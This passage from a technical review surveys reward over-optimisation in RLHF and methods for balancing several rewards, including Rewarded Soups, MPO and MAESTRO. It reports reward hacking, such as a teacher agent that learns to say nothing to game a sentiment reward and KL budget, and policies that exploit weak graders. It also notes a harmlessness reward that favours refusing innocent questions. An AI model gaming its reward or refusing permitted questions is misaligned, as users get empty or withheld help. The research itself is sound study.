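Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less, although only two sizes were compared, which is not much evidence for a trend. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

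The fall in the gold score requires systematic errors in the proxy, such as a type of response that the proxy scores highly and the gold model scores badly. Random errors alone wouldn't cause it. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward. On average, half of any increase in the proxy score is then real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

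Gao and colleagues found that runs with different KL penalties lay on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, so a stronger penalty only made a run stop earlier along it. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Limits for two rewards at once

Each of several proxy rewards can have its own peak, so a single stopping time may be too late for one and too early for another. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to hold each reward near its peak. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the generated line matches the one a person wrote, counting synonyms as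 matches. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned both lines the same intent, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

Moskovitz and colleagues used a separate evaluation score instead of human ratings. It averaged three measures of word overlap with the human-written line and three measures of diversity and length. They chose these measures so that the score would eventually fall as either reward rose, not to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether constraints avoid a known decline, but it does not show how common such declines are.

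To find the peaks, which they call proxy points, they trained five policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. The evaluation score rose and then fell for both rewards. They then fitted a surface to all ten runs, showing how the evaluation score varied with the METEOR and intent scores together. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, a combination that no run had reached and that differed from the proxy points found one reward at a time.

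Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards. But they studied only one pair of rewards and could not vary its correlation. A shift can also occur with uncorrelated rewards if the best level of one depends on the level of the other.

They compared five ways of using the rewards:

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum, with a KL penalty |
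| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance from the proxy points, with fixed weights |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum, with each reward at or below its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model, with each reward at or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model, with each reward exactly at its proxy point |

The multipliers in ξ-PPO can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. In μ-PPO, the multipliers cannot fall below zero, and the intent score drifted past its proxy point.

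ξ-PPO and μ-PPO achieved the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. This was a fair comparison in one important respect, since PPO and PPO-SAT each had ten runs for tuning their weights, as many as the search for proxy points used. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO. All-PPO did worse, apparently because maximising rewards while also capping them made training unstable.

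Setting both thresholds 10 per cent lower made the score rise faster but level off sooner, while setting both 10 per cent higher brought over-optimisation back. Proxy points located jointly worked better than those located separately.

Finding thresholds this way takes ten extra runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues tried adjusting them during a single run of double length. They used Nelder–Mead, a simple search method, with occasional checks of the evaluation score. This gave strong results with less than a fifth of the total training steps, but they caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good pair.

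All these methods need some access to the measure the designer really cares about. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to a single learned reward model by training several policies without a KL penalty, comparing them with a gold model, and using the most cautious proxy point as the threshold.

### Over-optimisation research since 2022

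The gold-model design is still in use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, pairs policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold standard. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. A length correction did not prevent over-optimisation.

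Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for an idealised case in which responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards. The gain over the reference model is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected best of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38 per cent if p is 1. The formula also suggests how to set the KL budget. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

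Aouad and colleagues checked the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with √(log M). This fit the data far better than M or √M did, but barely better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990 for the smallest proxy). They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so the rule still needs testing on trained policies.

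A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these models' judgments for DPO on newly generated text. On human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by the same gold judge.

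When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference. A smaller check with another gold judge was inconclusive.

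Results on policy size are mixed:

- In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak grader at similar rates, although the larger ones gave better answers overall.
- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less exploitation in larger models that process images, but still a rate of 11.9 per cent at 32 billion parameters with the best reward design.
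- In one coding environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), exploitation became substantial only at 7 billion parameters and increased at 14 billion.

These differences are plausible if any model can easily exploit some flaws, such as a preference for long text, while exploiting others requires working out how the grader operates. Experiments with a small model may therefore reveal only the reward's easily exploited flaws.

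### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Sentiment rewards are easy to exploit because they score tone and ignore almost everything else. The policies trained without a penalty in GRUE showed that general praise earns a high score whatever the prompt. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, found a less obvious exploit in a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, and the base model Mixtral 8x7B, which is far larger than GPT-2, wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward equal to the reply's sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

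Cohen and colleagues gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, measured from the same base model. They had tried an ordinary penalty, but the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never improved. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were empty too.

The classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. Suppose a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while an empty one takes 8 tokens. A conversation then has room for six friendly exchanges, which earn 5.4, or 32 empty ones, which earn 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Adding a constant to a reward normally makes no difference, but it does when the agent controls how many rewards it collects. Subtracting 0.5 from each score would have reduced the reward for an empty reply to zero,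 although the agent might then have found another exploit.

The KL budget failed to prevent this because only the first few empty lines add much to the divergence. After those, the base model itself predicts more empty lines, so continuing the pattern adds almost nothing. In general, a policy that always does something the reference model does with probability p, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a divergence of log(1/p). A budget of 10 nats therefore allows a policy to always show a behaviour that the reference model would show once in 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats allows one that it would show once in 485 million.

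The agents with a budget of 10 nats also moved towards silence, though less completely. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to that of the 10-nat agents in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to that of the 20-nat agents in 89 per cent. Cohen and colleagues trained only three 20-nat agents and four 10-nat agents, and they discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned too little reward.

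Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. Behaviour can therefore change completely while the average divergence per token stays low, so researchers should also check the total divergence.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem is not limited to this reward. A reference model imitates people imperfectly, and in unfamiliar situations it gives some probability to simple behaviour that no person would show. Training can then amplify that behaviour with only a small increase in KL divergence. Their proof concerns an idealised predictor, and the experiment supports only part of the argument. They propose a reference model that requests help when its uncertainty is high, but no practical version exists.

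### Qualities that no reward protects

Training can also damage a quality it doesn't target. Agnihotri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each of three rewards and scored each policy on all three.

| Trained on | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
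| All three, with MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Each policy scores well on its own reward and below zero on the others. The comparison lacks the starting model's scores, so it does not show how far each quality fell.

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to write summaries that people would prefer, with no reward for preserving emotion. They then compared the trained policies with their starting point, measuring how much sentiment varied across the summaries. A low variance means that most summaries are close to neutral.

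| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Variance fell in every case, and three annotators who compared 50 pairs also found the PPO summaries more neutral. Unexpectedly, variance fell further as β rose, although a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the starting model, whose variance was 0.210. The trend would have to reverse at some higher β, unless the training or the measurement differed from the description.

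Krasitskii and colleagues split the influence of each part of the training objective separately into positive and negative shares. About 82 per cent of the penalty's own influence was negative, which doesn't support their claim that the penalty accounts for about 82 per cent of the total pressure against emotional words. Weakening the penalty on those words raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, which is better evidence that the penalty contributes to that pressure.

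A lower bound suits qualities that the designer wants to preserve but not increase. Its multiplier stays at zero while the quality is above the threshold, so the bound does not compete with the main reward unless the quality drops too low. The designer still has to think of the quality in advance and find a way to score it, and that score is another proxy that training can exploit.

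## One system for many trade-offs

Training on a weighted sum produces one policy for one preference vector, so a developer who wants to offer users several trade-offs has to train and store a policy for each. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 preference vectors for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Runs in Lee and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 9.3 GPU hours, and at that rate 66 runs would take more than 600 GPU hours. A coarser grid takes less time but leaves gaps, because outcomes can change sharply between neighbouring weights.

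To avoid training a new model for each preference, researchers either train one model per reward and combine the models to suit each preference, or train a single model that takes the preference as an input. Most of their tests use models with about 7 billion parameters.

### The ideal mixture is a product

Let π_k be the best KL-penalised policy for a single reward r_k, which is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r_k(y)/β). Raising each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives

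π₁(y)^w₁ · … · π_N(y)^w_N = π_ref(y) · exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + w_N r_N(y))/β) / constant.

The reference probability appears only once on the right because the weights add up to one. After rescaling, this is the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. So in principle, N training runs are enough for every preference vector.

The four-review example confirms this. The sentiment-only policy writes the long positive review 21 per cent of the time, and the length-only policy 25 per cent. With equal weights, the product is the square root of 0.21 × 0.25, or 0.229. The products for all four reviews add up to 0.776, and 0.229 divided by 0.776 is 30 per cent, matching the policy trained with equal weights. This share is higher than under either single-reward policy because the product favours responses to which both policies give a reasonably high probability. Choosing one of the two policies at random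 would produce that review only 23 per cent of the time.

The result holds only if each policy is the true optimum for its reward, with the same reference model and β. If one policy was trained with β = 0.1 and the other with β = 0.2, equal exponents give the first policy's reward twice the influence of the second's.

### Multi-objective decoding: mixing next-token scores

A real language model cannot sample from the product exactly, because that would mean rescaling over all possible responses. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead apply the product one token at a time. At each step, every model scores the possible next tokens. The method averages the log probabilities using the preference weights and picks the token with the highest average. Changing the preference requires no training.

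This shortcut ignores differences between the models' probabilities for later text. Suppose a review can begin with "Overall" or "Honestly", and each of two models gives both words a probability of 50 per cent. After "Overall", the two models give the same probabilities to every continuation. After "Honestly", one model gives two possible endings probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the other model reverses them. With equal weights, the exact product begins with "Overall" 62.5 per cent of the time, but the token-by-token method scores the two words equally.

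Shi and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B models they had trained with PPO on one reward each. On Reddit summaries, the method's trade-off curve was generally above those of Rewarded Soups, which averages parameters, and separately trained weighted-sum policies. On assistant dialogues, it beat Rewarded Soups for every pair of rewards but did worse than the separately trained policies at balancing harmlessness and humour. With three equally weighted rewards, its overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher than that of Rewarded Soups.

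A combination of models should not beat weighted-sum policies that have reached their optimum. The summarisation result therefore suggests that either those policies had not reached it or the combination had moved further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues could not measure that distance because their method picks tokens without sampling, so they offer example responses as evidence that the text stays close to the reference model.

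The method can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general answer quality. The weights in the table are for coding, safety and quality, in that order.

| Model or weights | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxicity |
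|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model alone | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Quality model alone | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

The combination beats the coding model on all four measures when most of the weight is on coding, but with equal weights it is worse at coding than any of the three models alone. The theory gives no guarantee here because these models were not all trained from the same reference model with the same β.

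Shi and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss when the single-reward models are imperfect. The bound is 2 · exp(C) · L, where L is the largest error in any response's log probability and C limits the KL divergence between the reference model and the others. It is useful when C is small, but when C is 5 nats it is nearly 300 times L, which is too loose to be much use for models that training has changed substantially.

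### Rewarded Soups: averaging parameters

Running several models for every token takes memory and computation. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, merge them into one model instead. They train one policy per reward from the same starting model and then average the parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N.

The coefficients λ can be the user's preference weights, or a developer can choose them by testing several mixtures on validation prompts. The merged model is no slower than an ordinary one.

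Averaging parameters approximates averaging next-token scores if training has changed the parameters only slightly, because the scores then change roughly in proportion to the changes in the parameters. Shi and colleagues point out that the two methods are identical if the models differ only in a final linear layer.

The approximation can fail badly when the models are further apart. An attention layer, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others, multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix. Flipping the sign of both matrices leaves the model's output unchanged. But averaging the original and flipped versions equally sets both matrices to zero, so the layer gives relevant and irrelevant tokens equal weight. Training from a shared starting point makes such mismatches unlikely. Rame and colleagues note that averaging does not work for networks trained from scratch.

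Weights outside the usual range can also break a merged model. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, Rewarded Soups repeated the same word over and over, while multi-objective decoding still produced readable text, which was harmful because of the negative weight on harmlessness.

Rame and colleagues' main hypothesis is that each reward of a merged model is at least the weighted average of the original models' rewards. This is a modest requirement, since choosing one of the original models at random for each request would achieve that average. Their results with LLaMA-7B met it. A harder test is whether merging models from two training runs can match a series of policies, each trained separately on a weighted sum of the rewards. They measured the area between each method's trade-off curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Rewarded Soups came close on news summaries,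 scoring 0.367 against 0.340 for the weighted sums, and did slightly better on Reddit summaries, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

Their experiments included film reviews, but both reward models for that task measured whether the answer was adequate. Two measures of adequacy probably conflict much less than, say, helpfulness and harmlessness, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well averaging works when objectives conflict strongly.

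Bone Soups, a later variant, trains its models on mixed rewards, for example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and adjusts the merging coefficients to match. It outperformed Rewarded Soups in tests by Lee and colleagues, but its trade-off curve collapsed at some mixture settings, including 0.6, the value the original paper recommends.

### MPO: a product with learned weights

*MPO* (mixing preference optimisation) multiplies single-reward policies together to find one compromise for everybody. If the weights are given, it uses them directly. Otherwise, it searches for weights that protect the worst-served objective, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but without reinforcement learning on the combined rewards.

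It first replaces each reward with β · log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)). For an optimal single-reward policy, this equals the original reward minus a constant for each prompt. Adding a point to every sentiment score therefore no longer affects the result, which avoids a weakness of MaxMin-RLHF. With these rewards, the objective for reward k, including the KL penalty, simplifies to

−β · KL(π ‖ π_k).

The best max-min policy is therefore the one that minimises its largest divergence from any single-reward policy. Its average rewards need not be equal. In the four-review example, MPO's weights would be about 0.49 on sentiment and 0.51 on length, whereas maximising the lower average reward requires about 0.40 and 0.60.

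The algorithm starts with equal weights. At each step, it samples 40 responses to a prompt from the reference model, calculates their probabilities under each single-reward policy, and adjusts the weights. The language models do not change.

The paper's smaller experiment used LLaMA 3.2-3B and IMDb reviews. The two goals were positive sentiment and conciseness, with shorter reviews preferred. The researchers trained a policy for each goal with DPO (β = 0.1) and a single-reward policy on both sets of preferences together. The learned weights were 0.386 for sentiment and 0.614 for conciseness.

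They compared this mixture with six others whose sentiment weights ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The learned mixture did best on the max-min objective, as it should if the search works. But one of the six had a weight of 0.4, so close to 0.386 that its policy must be nearly the same. With two rewards, trying a few weights may be enough, since doing so requires no training either. A search becomes more useful as the number of rewards grows.

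On 400 prompts, MPO balanced sentiment and conciseness, while the single-reward policy largely failed to write positively. The MPO paper shows these scores only as plots. Chakraborty and colleagues' single-reward policy did poorly on conciseness instead, so which goal suffers under a single reward may depend mainly on the mix of preferences in the data.

A larger experiment combined helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in Qwen 2.5-7B. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred each policy to the reference model, leaving out ties.

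| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rewarded Soups | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | Rewarded Soups | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% |

MPO has the highest minimum across the three goals at both settings of β. With β at 0.1, however, it leads Rewarded Soups by only 1.5 points on this measure and has a lower average (51.2 against 53.5 per cent), and all three methods are less helpful than the reference model. Because Rewarded Soups used equal weights while MPO learned its own, the comparison does not show whether MPO's advantage comes from multiplying policies or from choosing better weights.

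### MODPO: cheaper runs, but still one per preference

MODPO reduces the compute needed for each run but not the number of runs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, adapted DPO to train on a weighted sum of objectives without reinforcement learning. The method needs pairs of responses labelled for one objective and a reward model for each of the others.

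With two objectives, the loss for a pair is

−log σ((β/w₁) · Δ − (w₂/w₁) · m),

where σ is the logistic function and w₁ is the weight on the objective that supplied the labels. Δ is the amount by which the policy, compared with the reference model, has shifted towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The margin m is the preferred response's score on the other reward minus the rejected response's score.

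Suppose the labels favour positive reviews, the other reward is for length, and both weights are 0.5. At the start of training, Δ is zero, so if the two reviews are equally long, the strength of the update is σ(0), or 0.5. The strength is 0.27 if the more positive review scores a point lower on length, and 0.73 if it scores a point higher. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which the more positive review is also the longer one.

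In theory, MODPO has the same optimal policies as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed that approach on safety and long-form question answering, using a third of the computation. The developer can reuse the reward models for every preference, but still has to train and store a separate language model for each preference. The formula also divides by w₁, the weight on the labelled objective, so it cannot handle a preference that sets this weight to zero.

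### Rewards-in-Context: asking for a score

A single model can serve many preferences if it learns to produce responses with requested reward values. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scores every response in a dataset with all the reward models and adds the scores to that response's prompt. Ordinary supervised training then teaches the model which kinds of response go with which scores. Poor responses are useful too, because they show the model what low-scoring responses look like.

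Few responses in the original data score well on every reward, so Yang and colleagues add a second stage. They prompt the model for responses with the maximum score on every reward except one, and a randomly chosen score on that one. They then score the responses, discard those that fall below a threshold on every reward, and train on the rest.

A user states a preference, not target scores, so the system has to translate. In the simplest version, a reward with a weight of at least 1/N gets its maximum as the target. A smaller weight w_i gets a target of

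N · w_i · (maximum − minimum) + minimum.

With two rewards that range from −2 to 3 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the targets are 3 and 0. Equal weights set both targets to 3. If the rewards conflict, reaching both targets may be impossible, and the model then has to extrapolate from its training examples. The formula also requires the developer to know each reward's range.

Yang and colleagues report that Rewards-in-Context achieves better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups and separate weighted-sum policies, using about 10 per cent of the GPU hours that the separate policies need. The size of the reduction depends on how many preference vectors the comparison covers. In Lee and colleagues' tests, with 11 vectors, Rewards-in-Context took about 20 per cent as long as the separate policies.

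### Panacea and MOC: training across preferences

*Panacea* builds on LoRA's small added matrices to insert the preference vector into the model's parameters. In each adapted layer, some of the numbers that scale these matrices are learned, while the others are the preference weights multiplied by a learned factor. Each training step draws a preference vector, inserts it and trains the model on the corresponding combined objective.

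As a result, the added parameters change linearly with the preference, much as they do in Rewarded Soups. But Panacea trains on the intermediate preferences, while Rewarded Soups trains only on the individual rewards and relies on averaging for the rest. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, this extra training did not make Panacea better. On BeaverTails (safety questions), its hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 7.72, compared with 8.79 for Rewarded Soups. Lee and colleagues had to reimplement Panacea and tuned only its learning rate, so the original version might have done better.

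*One Model for All*, by He and colleagues, introduces MOC (multi-objective control), which writes the preference weights into the prompt and trains with PPO. One of its two objectives is the usual weighted sum. The other penalises the squared difference between the model's average rewards and the preference vector, once it exceeds a threshold. At each step, MOC balances the two with a version of the min-norm problem that, like PAMA's, avoids computing separate gradients. This made it possible to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 graphics card.

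The penalty makes sense only if the rewards and the weights are on comparable scales. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, average rewards of 1.6 and 0.4 have exactly the requested ratio, but the penalty pushes both down. In defence of this kind of effect, He and colleagues argue that users want the right balance, not just the highest scores. Still, the zero point and scale of a learned reward are arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for 0.8 to be the right target.

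| | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | Weighted sums | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
| Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.22 | 9.26 | 9.05 | 8.91 |
| Rank agreement, humour and helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement, harmlessness and helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Rank agreement is measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the outcomes follow the same order as the preferences. On this measure, MOC is clearly better than Rewards-in-Context but no better than the weighted sums. MOC's lead in hypervolume is partly due to its 11 preference vectors, compared with five for the weighted sums. On humour and helpfulness, the gap is too large to be explained by that alone, so the weighted-sum policies probably stopped well short of their optimum.

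He and colleagues also tested MOC on four random sets of preference vectors absent from training. Its outcomes still followed the preferences, and in most cases dominated those of Rewards-in-Context. Since training covered the whole range in steps of 0.1, this shows that the model can handle preferences that fall in the small gaps between those it was trained on.

### MAESTRO: choosing which preferences to train on

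A single model sees a limited number of examples, so the choice of preferences during training matters. Lee and colleagues tested this by drawing preference vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of weights that add up to one. When both of its parameters are 5, most draws are near equal weights and only about 0.2 per cent have a weight above 0.9, compared with about 41 per cent when both are 0.5. Setting the parameters to 5 worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it produced nearly the same outcome at every preference. Setting them to 0.5 restored the range of outcomes.

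Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts this distribution during training. The preference is part of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The software draws eight preference vectors, generates a response for each and scores the responses.
2. It shifts the distribution towards preferences with low scores. If prompts that ask mainly for harmlessness score badly, the harmlessness parameter rises and such prompts become more common. If balanced preferences score worst, both parameters rise and the draws cluster around the middle.
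3. It draws preferences from the new distribution for 64 prompts and updates the model with PPO, using the weighted sum of rewards for each prompt's preference.

Lee and colleagues call the part that changes the distribution an adversary, because it lowers the expected score that PPO is trained to raise. The adversary never concentrates only on the worst preference, since which preference is worst could change abruptly from step to step. It replaces each score with a smoothed rank within the batch of eight, so that the reward with the largest scale doesn't dominate. PPO still uses the original rewards.

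A low score does not always mean there is room for improvement. In the four-review example, the best possible weighted return is 0.83 if all the weight is on sentiment, 0.76 if it is all on length, and only 0.565 with equal weights. An adversary that looks for low returns would keep choosing the balanced preference even after the policy had reached its optimum there. A better target would be the gap between the current return and the best possible one, but finding the best would require the separate training runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid.

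Lee and colleagues' direct test of the adversary gave more encouraging results. They compared it with three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF, a set of assistant dialogues. No fixed distribution was best for both pairs of rewards. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on each pair. Its gain was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and large for humour and helpfulness.

The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, averaged over five seeds. The minimum is the weighted return at the worst-served preference, and the GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

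| Method | Harmless, helpful: hypervolume | Harmless, helpful: minimum | Humorous, helpful: hypervolume | Humorous, helpful: minimum | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 18.78 or more |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 8.95 |

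Chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain leads this large. Training MAESTRO once to cover every preference takes 8.95 GPU hours, about as long as training an ordinary policy for one preference. Training all 11 separate weighted-sum policies takes 101.94 GPU hours. The time saved grows with the number of preferences a developer wants to offer, although covering more finely spaced preferences may eventually need longer training.

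The model's responses change as expected with the weights. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it lists several if all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about laws and licences if the weights are equal, and refuses to answer if all the weight is on harmlessness.

The model also learned something about following preferences in general. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed the prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness, then did the reverse with a second model. Each covered most of the range of trade-offs for the pair it had not trained on. The original model, given the same prompts, covered only a fifth to a quarter of that range. Both pairs include helpfulness, so a test with two entirely new rewards would provide stronger evidence.

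Writing the preference in the prompt is not enough by itself to make a model follow it. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO, which also puts the preference in the prompt but trains with an online form of DPO. For each prompt, it generates two responses and marks the one with the higher weighted reward as better. If the starting model's responses hardly differ in how they trade one reward for another, changing the weights rarely changes which response wins, so training does little to teach the model to follow the weights. In their setup, MO-ODPO gave nearly the same outcome at every preference, even after several passes through the data. The original work, with a larger model and longer training, obtained a range of outcomes.

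### Testing with other reward models

All these scores come from the reward models used in training, so some of the gains could come from exploiting those models' errors. Lee and colleagues checked this for harmlessness and helpfulness by rescoring the existing responses with a different reward model for each quality. MAESTRO still had the best trade-off curve on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. The curve for Rewards-in-Context dropped sharply, to well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning.

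Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to Rewards-in-Context's training, which imitates responses that particular reward models scored highly and so may teach it features that only those models reward. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning can exploit such features too, and the test does not identify which features were responsible. Unrealistic target scores may also have contributed, since the method sets both targets to the maximum when the weights are equal.

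The result on BeaverTails is more reliable than the one on HH-RLHF, where the harmlessness reward used in training favours refusing even innocent questions. Most BeaverTails questions are harmful, so a refusal is often the right answer. Even on BeaverTails, though, only one new reward model scored each quality, and agreement between two reward models doesn't guarantee that people would agree with either.

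### Comparing the methods

The table compares the methods for N rewards and M preference vectors, with M usually much larger than N.

| Method | Training runs | Models kept | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weighted sums | M | M | The developer knows the preferences before training |
| MODPO | M, without reinforcement learning | M | Labelled pairs for at least one objective, and reward models for the rest |
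| Rewarded Soups | N | N stored, one merged model running | Same architecture and starting model, with parameters that stay close |
| Multi-objective decoding | N | N, all running | Same tokenizer, and for the theory, same reference model and β |
| MPO | N, plus a search for weights | N, all running | Same reference model and β |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1, in several stages | 1 | Known reward ranges and achievable targets |
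| Panacea | 1 | 1, with added parameters for each reward | A suitable distribution of preferences, fixed in advance |
| MOC | 1 | 1 | Rewards on a scale comparable with the weights |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 1 | A model that can learn to follow weights in its prompt |

N models trained with LoRA can run at once without taking N times the memory, because they can share the original parameters and differ only in the small added matrices. Each model still has to score every token.

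The best choice also depends on how often the rewards change. With Rewarded Soups or multi-objective decoding, adding a reward takes one more training run, and the existing models remain usable. MPO also requires a new search for weights. A single model normally has to be retrained on all the rewards, although MAESTRO's results with changed prompts suggest that it might handle some new combinations without retraining.

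## What carries over to larger models

An experiment on a 125-million-parameter model may establish a mathematical property of an algorithm, rank competing methods, measure the size of an effect, or show that two rewards conflict. Model size affects these kinds of result to very different degrees, so some may carry over to much larger models far better than others.

### Mathematical properties

Proofs about an update rule rarely depend on the number of parameters. GRPO produces the same two advantages for total rewards of 0 and 1 as for 0 and 2, whether the model is GPT-2 or has a trillion parameters. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy also holds at any size.

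A property can still matter more or less in a larger model, because the larger model behaves differently at the start of training. Suppose GRPO trains on groups of 16 responses, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under a length limit. The correctness reward provides no training signal when all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, this happens with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

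| Success rate | Groups in which correctness does not vary |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | Almost none |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 85% |

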